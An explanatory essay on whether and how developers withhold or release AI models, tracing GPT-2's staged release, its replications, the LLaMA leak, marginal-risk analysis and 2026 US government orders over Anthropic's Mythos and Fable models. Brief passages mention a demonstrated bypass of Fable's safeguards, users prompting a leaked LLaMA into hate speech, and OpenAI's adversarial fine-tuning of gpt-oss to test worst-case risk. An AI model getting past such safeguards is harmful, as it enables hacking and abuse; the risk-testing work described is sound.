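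The history of GPT-2 is a fair reason to ask a developer for proof, but it is weak evidence that Mythos was harmless, because a program that writes plausible news stories and one that breaks into computers pose different dangers. The resemblance also doesn't show that the earlier decision led to the later one. Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI in 2019, which makes some influence likely, but Anthropic doesn't mention GPT-2 in either of its Glasswing announcements.

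Between GPT-2 and Mythos, developers continued to withhold specialised systems over safety concerns, with much less attention from the press. In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a short recording, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI demonstrated Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech to copy a speaker, and limited it to a small group of partners for similar reasons. Scientific American's report that no major developer since GPT-2 had deemed a system too dangerous for the public is therefore true only of companies' leading general-purpose models.

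### Who can use these models now

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. Ten days later, it defended the safeguards on Fable 5 by citing thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a method that bypassed them broadly, though it conceded that someone probably would eventually. Anthropic may have built such safeguards in the meantime, but it seems more likely that it accepted a lower standard than its earlier wording implied.

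Today the public and vetted specialists use the same underlying model under different restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the version for general use, and Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Since November 30, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government, as Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

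OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, giving everyone a weaker model first. Anthropic can instead give the public and specialists the same model and vary what it blocks for each group. It can do this only because it runs the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the restrictions.

### The US government's part

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, American law left the decision to release it largely to the company. A California statute required large developers to assess catastrophic risks but did not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model, and it capped fines at $1 million per violation, as the law firm CMS explained in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

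On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The government would also help choose those partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

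Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that Anthropic understood someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Transformer's *Washington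 made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it came without formal testing and after the model was already in use. The government gave no comparable public account, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

Two weeks after the order, the government allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

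The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied, writing that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". On June 26 it opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8.

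### Whether the choice is still voluntary

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. He contends that the order against Anthropic acted as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent meant little. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the companies' own statements support his account of the main events.

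The framework has not settled the matter. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

Developers can still choose to be more cautious than the government wants. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April without being ordered to, and it designed its own verification programmes. But releasing a leading American model widely is no longer solely the developer's decision, because since June a developer cannot count on being allowed to do so when the government wants more caution.

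The government could act so quickly because Anthropic held the weights. If the company had published them, an order to Anthropic would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded. Supporters of API access value the power to withdraw a model, but anyone who can compel the developer gains that power too. Whether this is a benefit depends on how much one trusts the government to use it fairly. Conner worries that an administration could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested.

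Trump's AI framework does not cover open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two advanced Chinese models.

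## The case for releasing weights

Nobody could have taken Fable 5 offline if it had been an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Supporters of open release accept this loss of control because they do not want a few companies to decide who may use or study the technology. They also doubt that withholding a model achieves much. They made several of their arguments in the dispute over GPT-2.

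### The objections of 2019

Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) argued that researchers need code and models to check one another's results. Nobody seriously doubted OpenAI's results, but OpenAI had earned that trust by publishing its earlier work. If other laboratories followed OpenAI in withholding models, some might make claims that outsiders could not test. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly feared that OpenAI's example would weaken the expectation of openness. That expectation counters the commercial reasons private laboratories already have to keep data and code to themselves.

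Zhang did not want every technology to be public. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose much of their power once people know about them. In his view, Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone knows that photographs are easy to fake. He thought wide access to GPT-2 would make people equally aware that text can be faked. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

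Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He pointed out that people communicate mainly in words and mostly use pictures to back them up. Learning to distrust text would therefore be far more disruptive than learning to distrust pictures, and websites might have to give up anonymity to make sure their users were human. The Cornell experiments give his argument some support, because readers gave no sign of suspecting that a machine had written the text, although GPT-2 had been in the news for months.

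Zelikman still expected a copy to appear online within a few months. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that 80 graphics processors could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. Small organisations could not afford this, but a foreign government trying to sway an election could, and that threat worried him most. But a delay of at least a couple of months would give people time to prepare. Howard remained undecided, because publication would bring misuse sooner and secrecy would leave fewer defences.

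### Whether defenders needed the weights

Several critics argued that defenders needed models like GPT-2 to detect synthetic text. The main evidence came from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who built the text generator Grover. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they trained several models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, a task on which guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the full-size Grover was right about 92% of the time. One based on BERT, a Google model designed for analysing text, scored 68%, while one based on a smaller Grover of about the same size as BERT scored 80%. They concluded that "release of generators is critical".

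Vanya Cohen, who had helped build a copy of GPT-2, similarly told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The need to detect generated text is a weaker reason to release weights than it seems, because developers can train a detector on samples of a model's text without having the weights. OpenAI had published such samples for GPT-2, and it built its own detector on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Access to a smaller version of a model also helps. When Zellers and colleagues had only a few samples from the largest version of Grover, adding text from a smaller version raised detection accuracy from around 50% to around 78%. Staged release can therefore give defenders part of what they need. The Grover team at first shared its largest model only with researchers.

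Releasing weights also helps people who want to escape detection, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model in private. Zellers and colleagues reported that Grover could identify news articles generated by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. But it missed most of the extremist texts that the Middlebury group generated after fine-tuning GPT-2.

### Two copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had never worked with this type of model before he set out to copy GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google supplied the expensive part, a large cluster of its AI processors, through a research programme that required no formal application from him. In June he announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

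An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince Leahy. He changed his mind after talking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He came to think that GPT-2 itself mattered less than having accepted safety norms in place before someone built a truly dangerous system.

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed poorly. His *Addendum* reports that it had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of prediction over long passages, while GPT-2 scored 8.6. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower scores are better. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He kept it private anyway, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, though this kept little of value from anyone.

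In August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, both recent master's students at Brown University, released one. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that the two students had copied it with no experience of language modelling. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they followed its published method and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. On most tests, their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's.

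How long a developer can hold back a model depends heavily on what everyone else publishes. The public waited about six months for a full-size copy of GPT-2, which Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released in August 2019. They adapted the published code for Grover, a similar model, and kept most of its settings, whereas Connor Leahy had to guess at several of OpenAI's settings in his own replication. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had accepted that "security through obscurity" would not work for GPT-2, since motivated people could replicate it.

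Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes new interest in the students' dataset, OpenWebText, after chatbots became popular.

### EleutherAI

Leahy took the opposite course with GPT-3. In July 2020, he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao as a Discord group for people who wanted to build an open equivalent. EleutherAI began with the Google processors that Leahy could still use from his GPT-2 project. The cloud computing company CoreWeave later agreed to provide graphics processors, and the group promised to publish the resulting weights.

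In March 2021 EleutherAI released two models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J, with six billion, followed a few months later and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in early 2022 and was for a time the world's largest open-source language model, according to EleutherAI, but it was only about a ninth the size of the full GPT-3. A skilled group had worked for a year and a half without matching the original, so withholding GPT-3's weights delayed an open copy for much longer than withholding GPT-2's had.

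EleutherAI gained a founder and some computing power through GPT-2, but the group's stated motive was GPT-3. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said the founders thought withholding GPT-3 was stifling research into the abilities, limits and biases of such models.

EleutherAI explained its release policy in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021). It expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to cause more than 99% of the damage. Well-funded organisations were already training large models, so the group thought it was futile to try to keep the technology from bad actors. It also wanted independent safety researchers to have models to study.

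The argument is plausible for state propaganda, which takes money and staff with or without a model. It is weaker if a model can supply a skill that a dangerous person lacks, because releasing the model would then enable more people to do harm. EleutherAI now works on safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models, which suggests that it takes such misuse seriously.

### Clark's retrospective

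Jack Clark, who had defended the staged release in 2019, reassessed it in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and that they were less significant than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was one OpenAI hadn't listed: producing low-grade content to make money online.

Clark thought OpenAI was wrong to imagine attackers as sophisticated as itself. Few such organisations exist, and misuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a simple interface could let unskilled people misuse language models. This is awkward for supporters of API access, because the companies behind ChatGPT and similar products had kept their weights private.

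He also regretted that OpenAI had not backed each predicted misuse with an experiment, as it had for synthetic news. And he suspected that withholding GPT-2 had provoked people into building their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. His examples were CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover, but only OpenGPT-2 fits well. The Grover team partly followed OpenAI's example, and Salesforce's researchers asked users in *CTRL* to report by email how they were using the model, so neither project looks much like a protest. People also have less reason to copy a model they can download, so a published GPT-2 would probably have been replicated less often regardless of how people felt about OpenAI.

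Clark's point about cost is stronger. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculated that the same job would cost $250 in 2024. That is a 200-fold drop in five years, which means the cost halved about every eight months. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gave a figure of only $20, but that matches the price of training the smallest version, so it is not comparable with Clark's figures. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project is a better comparison. By early 2026 it could train a model about as capable as the full GPT-2 for under $100. Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, which implies that the cost halved about every ten months or faster.

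These figures show that withholding a model only delays its spread. Whether the delay is useful depends on what people do with the time, and the delay is longer for models that are expensive to train. At Clark's rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would fall to $100,000 in about six and a half years, but another company could publish an equivalent much sooner. The spread of the most expensive models therefore depends more on the decisions of a few rich developers than on falling prices.

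Clark had also become wary of licensing AI development and of rules that would make large open models harder to release, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He still supported the GPT-2 announcement's advice that governments monitor the abilities and social effects of AI systems.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta tried gated release, a compromise between publishing weights and withholding them in which only approved applicants receive them. It offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later a 4chan user posted a link to the whole package, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* (2023). Meta sent takedown requests, but people were already adapting the models to run on ordinary hardware. Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on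 a laptop. A software engineer turned the same version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech.

The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* (2023) compared the leak with GPT-2. It suggested that OpenAI might have been right about the risks and noted that the company could still filter and control GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It also cited Reddit users who said that Meta had approved applicants without asking much. One can conclude that restricting access fails as soon as one approved user shares the file, and that only an API protects a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley similarly argued in a June 2023 letter to Meta that developers could control centralised models more effectively than open ones.

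*Runaway LLaMA* argued that open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done significantly more good than harm, and that LLaMA would help small developers and researchers. The leak of LLaMA's weights mostly penalised people who followed the rules. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA held back their weights while they talked to Meta, whereas anyone who ignored the licence could use the leaked model as they liked.

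Neither side could yet measure the effects, and The Decoder expected the leak of Meta's model to show whether OpenAI's fears were justified. The leak is better evidence about loose gating than about gating in general, because Meta took applications from universities, governments and non-governmental organisations, while OpenAI had negotiated individually with a few GPT-2 partners. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloadable models but still worthwhile, because it makes sharing somewhat harder. The Stable Diffusion leak disrupted its developer's plans less, since Stability AI had meant to publish the weights anyway.

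### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes assessing a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A list of harmful ways to use LLaMA does not, on its own, show that releasing it made the world more dangerous. An analyst first describes a specific threat and establishes how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

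Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models varied with the threat. It was considerable for image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent, but small at that time for the automated discovery of software flaws. For most kinds of misuse, earlier studies had not collected enough evidence to assess the marginal risk.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way when it released the full GPT-2. The rising baseline is a worse problem when there are many developers, because each can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available while the total risk keeps growing.

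The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, applied the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions on future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and prepare to act if necessary. OpenAI had asked for similar monitoring in 2019.

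### OpenAI's return to open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published both on the same day, after testing how much harm a capable attacker could do with the larger one.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tested the model by deliberately training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology they gave it web access and tasks related to creating biological threats, and for hacking they used problems from security competitions. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" capability level in both areas. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

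This test measured marginal risk, or how much a model adds to existing threats. Clark had found that kind of experiment missing from the original case against releasing GPT-2, and the Middlebury group had not measured marginal risk when it fine-tuned the model. However, the result holds only for the training methods that OpenAI tried in 2025, and someone may find better ones.

### Stronger open models

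In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading closed models by some months. Alex Stamos had predicted roughly that lag in their ability to find bugs.

GPT-2's harmlessness is a poor guide to models that can break into computers because, according to Clark, the misuses came after the models improved. Even Zhang, who wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2, thought that nobody should make destructive technologies easily accessible if they are dangerous enough. A model that can break into a hospital's network is closer to that category than to Photoshop, because scepticism can help people resist faked images but cannot protect a network.

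Defenders can use an open model too, and they can run it on confidential code without sending it to an outside company. But they have to repair every serious flaw and get users to install the fix, while an attacker needs to find only one that somebody has missed. A few months' warning is therefore more useful for software security than it was for fake news.
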